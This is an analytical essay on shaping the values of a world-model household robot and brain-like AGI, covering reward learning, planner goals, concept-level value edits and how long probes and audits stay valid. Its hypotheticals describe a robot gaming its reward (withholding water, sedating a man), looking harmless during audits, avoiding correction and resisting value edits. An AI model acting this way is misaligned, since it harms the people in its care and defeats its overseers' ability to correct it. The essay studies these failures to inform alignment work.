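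When a language model is trained to value one thing, what else it comes to value depends on what its training text suggests about people. A robot's value function has no characters learned from text, but its values can also spread to other situations that its world model represents similarly, which may have little to do with anyone's character. For example, if developers reward the robot for keeping a man's bedroom quiet, and the world model represents "quiet" and "nobody is calling for help" in nearly the same way, the robot will come to value both.

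### Whether post-training is still cheap

Shaping values after pretraining looked more attractive when post-training was short and mainly taught models to behave well. Developers now use reinforcement learning to teach mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. Ettinger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 an extra three weeks of reinforcement learning, which took about 12 percent as many chip-days as the main pretraining run, not counting the earlier post-training. This figure comes from a single open model, and companies seldom publish comparable figures for their largest systems.

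Most of that computing goes toward skill, so it doesn't show that good conduct now takes a lot of computing to train. But the training may make good conduct harder to preserve. Some recent recipes for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks omit the KL penalty because the developers want the model to move far from its starting point. Rewarding the model for passing tests can then more easily produce behaviour that no person would have written. Tice and colleagues did not test this kind of training, and they leave open whether early dispositions survive much more post-training than they used.

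Reinforcement learning would make up a large share of the robot's training from the beginning, because the robot has to learn how to move. The training needed to make it competent is distinct from the training needed to direct that competence toward a particular outcome. A good world model could reduce both.

### Reward learned in imagined play

The best evidence that values can be shaped after the world model is trained comes from Dreamer 4, whose world model learned from Minecraft recordings without any reward. As *Reinforcement Learning* explains, Dreamer 4's developers then trained a policy to copy the recorded players, and afterwards improved it in play simulated by the world model. They fitted the reward functions for this last stage to the event records in OpenAI's dataset.

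Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from such recordings, and that it far outperformed OpenAI's earlier offline agent with, by their count, a hundredth of the data. Imagined practice made the policy more reliable and faster than copying alone did. In the copying stage, a policy built on the world model's internal states did better than one built on Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, or one trained from scratch. Goal-free training therefore made the later, goal-directed stage more productive, which is what the household-robot proposal needs.

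The recipe resembles a language model's because the policy learned to copy people before it was trained with reward. A policy that has copied human players can already chop trees and dig, so training with reward selects and refines behaviour that people would recognise. A household robot could start the same way, by copying operators who move gently around the frail man. If its developers skipped the copying and trained the policy from scratch on reward alone, the robot would start without the operators' skills or whatever decent habits it would have learned from them.

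Minecraft also makes it unusually easy to choose a reward. The game records whether a player has picked up a diamond, and a diamond in the inventory is exactly what the developers wanted. Nothing in a kitchen records whether the man had a good morning. Developers could give him a button to press when he is content and reward the robot for each press. Imagined practice would then let the robot discover that he presses the button more often if it withholds his glass of water until he does.

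In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that when an agent learns from reward, its value function normally gets better at predicting reward, and its desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including the reward function's mistakes. His example is an AI that gets positive feedback by kidnapping its judges' families. A more accurate world model doesn't help, because it lets the agent find such opportunities sooner.

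### A goal supplied to the planner

After V-JEPA 2 was trained, one photograph was enough to give a robot arm a new goal. With additional photographs for the intermediate steps, the arm picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65 to 80 percent of trials.

Installing values this way takes about as little effort as it could, but a photograph is a crude way to specify what someone wants. The planner scores a predicted scene by its distance from the whole picture. Suppose the developers photograph a cup on its shelf while the man is sitting in his chair nearby, and he is in bed when the robot later starts work. If the misplaced cup adds 2 to the distance and the empty chair adds 5, a robot able to lift him would improve the score more by putting him back in the chair than by putting the cup back on the shelf. The score also leaves out everything outside the frame, so a plan that knocks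 over a lamp behind the camera isn't penalized.

LeCun's answer is to give the planner more than one cost. In the 2022 proposal that introduced the joint-embedding architecture, he divides the agent's costs into an intrinsic part, which developers wire in and learning can't alter, and a trainable critic that predicts future costs. He has since described the wired-in safety terms as guardrails. For the robot arm, the total might be

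$$C(a) = \lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1 + \sum_j \lambda_j\, g_j(\hat z_{t+1}, \dots, \hat z_{t+H}),$$

where each $g_j$ measures one kind of harm along the predicted path and $\lambda_j$ sets how heavily it counts.

Suppose a fast movement ends at a distance of 1 from the goal, and a slow one, still unfinished, is at a distance of 3. If the fast movement has a 30 percent chance of striking the man and the weight on that harm is 10, the fast movement has a cost of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 and the slow one has a cost of 3, so the arm moves slowly. LeCun argues that the guardrails enter every decision because such an agent produces an action only by minimising its costs, whereas fine-tuning leaves a language model with tendencies that an unusual prompt may get around. He compares the guardrails to the drives that evolution built into animals.

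That is an advantage of having a separate planner, but a guardrail can prevent only the harms it measures. If the man is under a blanket and the harm term fails to register him, the fast movement has a cost of 1 and the planner chooses it. One reader of Byrnes's work said of wired-in drives in general that simple code can recognise that an animal is eating sugar, but nobody can write simple code that recognises human flourishing. Limits on speed and force are easy to wire in, and a kitchen robot should have them. A guardrail against frightening someone would have to use a concept that the world model has learned, and developers would first have to find that concept in the model. Byrnes also criticises LeCun's general position in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which lists LeCun among developers who either dismiss the risk of extinction from AI or rely on plans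 that Byrnes thinks fail under scrutiny.

### Attaching value to a concept

In 2023 Byrnes described a way to use a learned concept directly as a goal. In his example, a person hears someone she greatly admires say that the moon is the best thing there is. She may start gazing at the moon, collecting moon-themed cards and wanting to be an astronaut, and she will be appalled at any plan to blow it up. On his account, one part of her brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value, and only the value of the moon concept has changed. This changes how she values other thoughts involving the moon, because a thought gets its value from its parts. The thought of a moon poster gets some of its value from the moon, some from posters and some from white circles on black backgrounds.

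In a simple form, the value of a thought or plan $p$ is a weighted sum over the concepts in it:

$$V(p) = \sum_i w_i\, c_i(p),$$

where $c_i(p)$ is how strongly the plan activates concept $i$ and $w_i$ is the value of that concept. Byrnes admits that the sum needs a correction for change over time. The thought of blowing up the moon contains the moon, so the formula as written would make it attractive. He suggests that the brain treats it as two steps, with the moon present and then absent, and values the loss with the opposite sign.

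For a brain-like AGI, developers would find the activations that stand for "human flourishing", set their weight extremely high, and perhaps set every other weight to zero. The AGI would then judge its plans by how strongly they activated that concept. Byrnes called the plan mediocre and said he could not predict how it would turn out, because the concept is a loose bundle of associations and he could not foresee what a powerful mind would make of it. But he thought a tolerable future was at least plausible, so he was more hopeful than researchers who expect any such attempt to miss its target almost entirely. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, had proposed something similar in 2022. According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the main difference is that Wentworth expects beliefs and desires to be mixed in one learned structure, while Byrnes expects two separate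 ones, which would make the edit more straightforward.

The plan requires the AGI to understand flourishing before anyone gives it that goal, but an AGI with that much understanding might also be able to resist the edit or hide from it. Byrnes hopes there will be a period when the AGI has formed the concept but is neither willing nor able to interfere. He says that isolating the AGI would help, and that running the first stage of training passively, by prediction alone, might help too. His plan is closest to the household-robot proposal at this point, because a passive first stage produces a goal-free world model. One reader saw the ability to pause training and change what the AGI cares about as an advantage over evolution, which could not do the same with a four-year-old child.

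A passive stage has drawbacks too. Byrnes notes that the AGI must learn that the real world is real and that videos are not, which may take some training with a robot body. The stage also limits which goals developers can choose. Byrnes picked flourishing over "I am being helpful and accepting correction" partly because the second concept is about the AGI itself. To find its activations, developers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its actions whether it is sincere or pretending. A world model that has only watched people has never helped anyone, so it may have a good concept of a helpful nurse but has no experience from which to form a concept of its own helpfulness. Many safety researchers would most like to install that kind of disposition, but it is least likely to exist during the pause before the AGI is given goals.

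### Two concepts that agree until it matters

Auditors already face the problem of labelling activations correctly, but here a labelling mistake gives the robot the wrong goal. Suppose the robot's developers want to attach value to "people are well". The world model also contains "people look well on camera", and the two are closely correlated in all the recordings. The developers give the concept they have found a weight of 10 and "the kitchen is tidy" a weight of 1. The table below shows four plans for the frail man's morning. The first two appear in the robot's recordings, and the planner has just generated the others.

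| Plan | People are well | People look well on camera | Kitchen is tidy | Score if they found "are well" | Score if they found "look well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring him breakfast | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Leave him in a cold room and clean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Help him with his painful leg exercises | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Give him an extra sleeping tablet and clean | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 9.9 |

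The two robots agree exactly on the familiar plans, but on the new ones, one helps the man exercise while the other sedates him because his face looks peaceful when he sleeps.

The developers might also have found a mixture of the two concepts. If $w$ of the 10 points of weight falls on being well and the rest on looking well, the familiar plans still score the same for every $w$. The tablet plan scores $9.9 - 0.7w$, so it beats breakfast whenever $w$ is below about 3.7. Tests on the familiar plans could not reveal this. The developers would have to stage scenes in which being well and looking well differ, such as an actor who smiles through pain, before the planner found a plan that exploits the difference.

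One of Byrnes's methods for finding the concept would make this mistake likely. He sketched a procedure in which people label videos second by second, marking moments that show human flourishing, and a scorer is trained to predict those labels from the AGI's internal states. The AGI would then get reward in proportion to how strongly its thoughts activated the scorer. He called it a lousy method with more than zero chance of working. But people who label videos can judge only what the camera shows, so if a smile fools them, they will mark the moment as flourishing when it isn't.

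Training by prediction may push in the same direction. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that coming across as honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how someone comes across helps to predict how the other person will react next. Similarly, to predict nearly every frame, a robot trained on camera images has to represent how the man looks, but his actual condition matters to its predictions only when it eventually changes what the camera sees. A language model has some help that the robot lacks, since people write about patients who looked fine but were not.

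Another reader proposed requiring the AGI to represent the world as objects in three-dimensional space, so that developers can state goals about the objects themselves and a picture of a happy person never counts as a happy person. This would deal with photographs and screens, but it would not distinguish sleep from sedation, because the body lies in the same position in both.

### Some goal and the right goal

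All three methods make it cheap to install a goal once the world model exists, and they leave different work for the people who have to make sure it is the right one:

| Method | What developers add | What they still have to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in imagined practice | A reward function and a period of simulated training | The reward must remain a good measure when the agent searches for ways to raise it |
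| Goal given to the planner | A photograph, plus any guardrail costs | The picture must leave out what doesn't matter, and the guardrails must cover what it can't show |
| Value attached to a concept | An edit to the value function | The concept must be the intended one, including in plans that nobody has tried |

When a language model needs little training to take on a value, it often needs little specification too. Asked for a considerate reply, the model draws on text by people who knew what "considerate" meant, and its habits fill in details that nobody specified. A planner fills in the details by search and can sacrifice anything the goal leaves out. The robot's developers would therefore need to do less training but more specification and testing. That trade could still be worthwhile for a robot with modest aims. A camera can check whether a plate is on the shelf, and a planner that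 can only move crockery has few unwanted ways to get it there.

Even with a correct concept of "human flourishing", an AI judges a plan only by the consequences it considers. Another researcher, commenting on Byrnes's work, imagined a person with good values who designs a cheap fusion generator for his garage and never asks whether it would make bombs easier to build. As an AI becomes able to design more things, it also has to become better at checking for such consequences, and giving weight to "human flourishing" doesn't make it check.

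### Byrnes's replies and his later doubts

In 2023, Byrnes raised several objections to his own plan, one of which is that an AGI that values only flourishing might neglect to recharge its batteries. An AGI with perfect foresight would recharge them as a step towards flourishing, but he doubts that a real one could work out every useful step from scratch. He would therefore let the old values fade gradually while a learning process gives new value to whatever has served flourishing. The AGI might then come to care about the useful steps for their own sake. He expects it to value them less than flourishing, so flourishing would have a decent chance of prevailing when the AGI reflects on what it wants.

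He also thinks the AGI would not deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would have to plan the deception first and would judge that plan by its present values. Similarly, a person who loves the moon is not tempted to tape a paper circle to the ceiling and persuade herself that it is the moon.

A reader replied that people do this constantly. Some who prize harmony, for instance, avoid every quarrel until their conflicts become impossible to solve. The reader's stronger objection was that a person who already takes the paper circle for the moon has reason to resist the truth. By her current values, accepting it would leave her worse off, because the paper is easy to protect and the real moon is not. The process that protects a good goal from corruption would therefore also keep a mistaken goal from being corrected. Byrnes accepted that an AGI built to his plan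 could fail in these ways. Developers of the robot that values peaceful faces should therefore look for the error before the planner starts using the concept, because a sufficiently capable robot would count their correction as a loss.

In 2025 *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* described him as more pessimistic about the plan than he had been two years earlier. *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, gives his main reasons. The plan fits badly with an agent whose concepts shift as it keeps learning. It would also produce a motivation system unlike that of any creature that has ever existed, so experience with people and animals gives little guidance about how it might go wrong. He added that the plan felt like "a hacky mess", though he said the same of the main alternative.

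That alternative is to design a reward function based on human social instincts. By 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he was "much more pessimistic" about installing desires directly and thought the reward function was by far the most important place to intervene. He still has ideas for installing goals, but only ones that are single concepts, concrete, tied to something developers can check immediately, or related to people's feelings. He doesn't know how to install a complicated description such as "what people would want if they knew more".

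The goals he can install are unsafe in a very capable AGI that pursues them without restraint. An AGI that wants people to be pleased with its answer today will tell them what they like to hear, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to take control and change their minds for them. A reward for other people's pleasure has a similar flaw, since an AGI could satisfy it by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He would therefore add a reward modelled on the human wish for approval, which in people can grow into pride in being honest and helpful. He would prefer an AGI that wants to work out the truth about the dangers of AI and tell people, even when they would rather not hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that the other plans look worse.

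These arguments are about systems that could outwit everyone on Earth, so they don't apply in the same way to a kitchen robot with a short planning horizon. No experiment has tested them, because nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Byrnes's newer plan still includes a passive first stage. To reward an AGI for other people's pleasure, developers need to know which of its internal states represent pleasure. Byrnes leans towards having the AGI watch many videos of people, so that it forms concepts of their emotions in order to predict what they will do, and then having programmers find and label those concepts.

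## How long early audits and early values last in an agent that keeps learning

An audit of the household robot's world model remains useful only if the network still matches, in the ways that matter, the one the auditors examined. Language-model developers nearly meet this condition. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that current models learn before release, and that updating one means retraining it on both the old data and the new. The robot's world model, however, would keep changing every day it worked.

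### What survives post-training

An auditor can test whether an early audit still applies by training a probe on a base model and using it unchanged on a model made from that base. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for four base models with a probe for harmful requests. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On the main test, AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, so the probe worked about as well on the successors as on the base models.

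The internal states had moved all the same. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe can survive this because it measures only the part of the difference that lies along its own direction. Suppose the two groups of prompts start $d$ standard deviations apart along that direction, and the difference then turns by an angle $\theta$ while its length and the spread of the scores stay the same. For bell-shaped scores,

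$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 3$, the AUC is 0.98 before any rotation, 0.97 after 30 degrees and 0.64 after 80.

The probes' faults carried over too. On a second set of prompts, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign requests that sounded harmful. If the robot's auditors train a probe for "locked" that actually detects a key, it may keep detecting keys for years.

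A probe can follow only a concept that somebody has already named. To find concepts that post-training has added, researchers use model diffing, the systematic comparison of two versions of a network. One tool for this, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features for both versions. Leaving out constants, it reconstructs their activations on a text $x$ as

$$h^{\text{base}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

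Feature $j$ is equally active in the base and chat models but has a separate direction $d_j$ in each. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ shrinks to zero, the feature appears to be new in the chat model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 features that looked new in the chat model, but most were misleading. Its training penalises long directions, so it set some base directions to zero even though they helped to describe the base model. It also described some shared concepts with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. A revised crosscoder found more features that were genuinely new, including some for false information and for particular reasons to refuse a request. Auditors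 who relied on the standard version would have spent most of their time on concepts that the base model already had.

Even when a concept stays in place, the model may start to use it differently. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. Probes read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training taught them to use what they represented. Probes also did well when the task was to tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but post-training made the models' answers worse on average. In another experiment, training on 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages, with little change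 in what probes could read from the texts. The household robot could similarly go on representing a sleeping person correctly but stop slowing down for one, and an audit of its world model alone would miss the change.

### When training continues

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two finished assistants, froze the probes and then updated the assistants in 12 ways. Storing the weights less precisely to save memory lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent, depending on the method. Across all the updates, AUC fell by at least that much in 57 percent of cases for probes that detect private information and in 8 percent for probes that detect refusal.

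Probes can go out of date even faster on a model that is still in training. In experiments on small language models, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, in a different arrangement. Running the same inputs through the old and new versions gives pairs of internal states, from which an auditor can fit a map

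$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + b$$

without any labels. A map of this kind restored the probes in all nine cases that Dingeto tested. Label-free realignment also repaired all 111 cases in Duan's study that needed it.

Realignment can't bring back information that the network has lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

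Some probes last much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained at step 400,000 of a model's pretraining still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. But that probe predicted the model's benchmark performance, and the robot's auditors need to track much narrower facts, such as whether a cupboard is locked.

These are all language models, so the numbers are only a rough guide for a network that predicts video and touch. Wang and colleagues warn that errors in world models can persist through updates, and they list continual updating as one source of failure that can occur without an attacker. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned world models that had learned without reward, but their task scores don't show whether a probe trained before the fine-tuning would still have worked afterward. Researchers therefore have to measure how well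 concepts persist in a robot's world model by testing that model.

### Why the robot's concepts would move

Byrnes expects much larger changes than fine-tuning produces. In *Foom & Doom 2* he describes learning and science as a cycle in which people produce ideas, keep those that work and build on them. A person who sees that a belief makes no sense can discard it permanently. He expects a brain-like AGI to do the same by constantly changing its weights, so even if its intentions are good at one moment, "it becomes a different AGI as you run it".

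The changes in a kitchen would be smaller, such as a family replacing its gas cooker with an induction hob. A robot that has learned to recognise a hot surface by the flame would then need a concept for a surface that is hot without one. The value function has never scored that concept, so the robot may treat the hob as a shelf.

Old concepts can also split. After months with the frail man, the model may learn to distinguish ordinary sleep from sleep after an extra tablet, when he breathes differently and takes longer to stir. At the first audit, the model represented both as "asleep", so they had the same value. Once it represents them separately, the value function may score them differently, and nobody has decided how it should score them.

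The robot's aims determine what it learns next. If it earns reward for clean plates, it will spend most of its time in the kitchen. Suppose 98 percent of its new recordings come from there and 2 percent from the bedroom. The prediction loss is an average over recordings, so an improvement in kitchen forecasts counts 49 times as much as an equal improvement in bedroom forecasts. The model could get worse at predicting people in bed while its average loss keeps falling.

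### A year with the household robot

Suppose the developers audit the world model in January, attach goals in February, and let the model learn from each day's recordings. By December, their findings would have aged at different rates:

| Early finding | Likely position in December | What should trigger a new test |
|---|---|---|
| The model distinguishes a sleeping person from blankets | Still true of the man if the robot sees him in bed often; uncertain for a visiting grandchild | A new person in the house, or a long gap in bedroom recordings |
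| A probe reads whether the cupboard is locked | The model probably still represents this, but the probe may no longer read it | Any change to the weights |
| The model can't tell pills from sweets | Probably false after months of watching the man take his pills | Recordings that show either being used |
| The model has no concept of being switched off | Doubtful once it has recorded what people do before and after using the switch | Each use of the switch |
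| The value function gives a low score to bumping a sleeping person (tested in February) | Unknown, even if the concept of a sleeping person is intact | Any change to the world model, the reward or the value function |

Audit findings about what the model doesn't know are the first to become outdated. The January audit guaranteed that no value function would treat pills and sweets differently, because the model couldn't tell them apart. That guarantee ends when the model learns to do so.

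Duan recommends rechecking probes by default after any fine-tuning, starting with those most likely to fail. A robot that learns every night would therefore need an automatic test every night. The developers could keep a fixed library of staged clips, run each new version of the model on them, and fit a map from the new internal states to the old ones. Where the map fits badly, a concept may have formed or split, and people should examine those cases.

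Testing a few concepts would not be enough. Suppose the auditors track 40 concepts, and each concept has an independent 5 percent chance of failing in any month. The chance that at least one fails in a given month is 87 percent. If nobody retests a particular concept for a year, the chance that it has not failed is only 54 percent.

A later audit also cannot recreate the conditions of the first. The robot now has aims, and if it expects a failed test to interrupt its work, it has a reason to look harmless. The auditors can reduce this problem by detaching the world model and testing it alone, on clips they chose. But the model will still have learned from a year of data that a goal-directed robot collected.

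### Updating desires too much or too little

The robot's expectations change when it finds out that the man now takes his pills at nine, while its desires change when it gets reward because he smiles at his tea. Byrnes thinks an AGI can't do anything important if it stops learning how the world works, so developers can choose only when to stop updating its desires.

Either choice creates a problem, which he describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. An AGI might learn its desires from labels that mark events as good or bad. If this learning never stops, the AGI eventually reaches situations where the labels no longer match what people meant by them, perhaps because of new technology. If the learning stops, the AGI's concepts still change, so its old desires no longer mean what they did. The robot with the contentment button might learn to withhold the man's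 water if its desires kept updating. If they stopped updating in February, they would give it no guidance on the difference between sleep and sedation.

The same page describes a similar dilemma about fixed values. If developers don't lock in a value such as "torture is bad", nobody can work out what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock it in, they prevent moral growth, and the AGI may break when its concepts change.

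A person whose concepts no longer fit a situation can think about it longer and consult their own moral reactions. Byrnes doubts that an AGI with an installed desire for "human flourishing" would do this. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or build new concepts that it doesn't yet value. One reader objected that language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes replied that today's models are fine mainly because they imitate people, which a brain-like AGI would not do.

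He finds both options in each dilemma unacceptable, and says he kept rejecting plans because of one option and then the other. If he has to choose, he now leans towards continuing to update, because human society already works that way. He also expects an AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that are important to it, which helps only if those values are good.

Developers could also pause only some updates. In Byrnes's account of compassion, the brain learns to recognise people when they are present and stops adjusting that recognition when they are absent, so people don't gradually stop caring about friends they can't see. Similarly, developers could update the robot's values about people only while a nurse is there to correct it. Byrnes later decided he had overstated the connection between pausing and kindness. He wrote that pausing by itself leads to things like phobias and risk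 aversion, so the reward has to target the right thing first.

### Errors that continual reward corrects

Continual reward can correct mistakes that a system trained once and then deployed would keep. After each action, the value function moves towards the return $G$ that actually followed:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(G - V).$$

Suppose the robot wrongly gives a value of 5 to putting the man's glasses in a drawer, when the true return is −5 because he complains. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value falls to 3, 1.4, 0.12 and then −0.9, so after four mistakes the robot prefers to leave the glasses alone. A robot with a frozen value function would keep putting them in the drawer every day.

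This is why Byrnes thinks language-model researchers worry too much about how an agent's values will generalise to new situations. Once the agent has acted, the situation is no longer new to it. In *Foom & Doom 2* he makes two exceptions. Some actions are irreversible, so a correction afterwards comes too late. For the household robot, dropping the frail man could be one of them. An agent may also deliberately avoid an experience that would change its desires, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. A robot that values peaceful faces could stay out of the room whenever the nurse is there to correct it.

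Learning from reward also only makes the value function fit the reward function better. If the man's complaints don't affect the reward, the robot will never learn to leave his glasses alone.

### Freezing, repeated audits and separate training

The simplest remedy is to freeze the world model after the goal-free stage and train only the value function and planner. The internal states then keep their meaning, so probes trained on them early still work later. V-JEPA 2 partly supports this approach for short tasks, because it froze the video encoder before training a predictor for the robot arm.

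The drawback of freezing the world model is that the robot never forms a concept of the induction hob. It could store notes about the hob in a memory, but a world model with no concept of burning without a flame may not be able to use them. Freezing also doesn't guarantee good forecasts in scenes the auditors never tested. Byrnes rules out freezing for a brain-like AGI.

A language-model experiment weakly suggests that freezing part of a model can limit its capability. Some models contain a router, which decides which parts of the network process each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that locking the router during reinforcement learning prevented training from collapsing, but the model ended up less capable than it did with another fix, which let its internal representations keep developing. The router is only one component, so we can't infer from this result how much capability a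 robot would lose if its whole world model were frozen.

Developers could instead freeze the running model for a month at a time while a copy on their own computers learned from old and new recordings. Auditors would compare the copy with the running version and install it only if it passed, and they could return to the previous version if something went wrong. The robot would be up to a month out of date, so the family would have to keep it away from the new hob until the next update. The developers would also have to pay for repeated training and for an audit that grows with the number of concepts.

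Byrnes doubts that such supervision would work for very capable systems. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a new company's strategy. Each decision depends on what the AI has learned, so even a supervisor who checks one decision in a thousand would have to learn nearly all of it. The objection is weaker for a kitchen robot, because people can usually judge the result without knowing how the robot reached it.

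The remaining option is to keep training the world model on prediction error alone and prevent the value function's errors from altering it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their world models this way, with a reward-free loss. Of the three remedies, this one reduces capability the least, because the world model can keep adapting. But the value function then has to score internal states that keep changing. Suppose the world model represents the robot bumping a sleeping person as (1, 0), and the value function multiplies the first number by −20. If an update to the world model changes that representation to (0, 1), the penalty disappears even though nobody has changed the reward or the value function.

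The map used to repair probes could in principle repair the value function as well, by converting each new state into the old format before scoring it:

$$V_{\text{new}}(z) = V_{\text{old}}(A z + b).$$

The conversion would work when concepts have only moved. If a concept such as "asleep" has split in two, the conversion may give both new concepts the old value, and people still have to decide whether that is right.

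Dingeto also tested a way to keep chosen concepts readable during training. Small extra outputs had to recover facts from the network's internal states, and the network was trained partly on their errors. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, new probes for 64 chosen words reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the method. The prediction loss rose by about 0.01, too little to distinguish from no change. The robot's developers could do the same for people, locks and the off-switch, but they would have to supply labels. Keeping a concept readable also doesn't ensure that the planner uses it well.

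For the household robot, it makes sense to train the copy on prediction error alone and put it into service only after the monthly audit. People could retest the value function at the same time and restrict the robot's most dangerous actions between audits. It would be much harder to audit and retest a brain-like AGI often enough. Byrnes expects that its concepts could shift severely through abstract thinking alone, before it had built or used any new technology.
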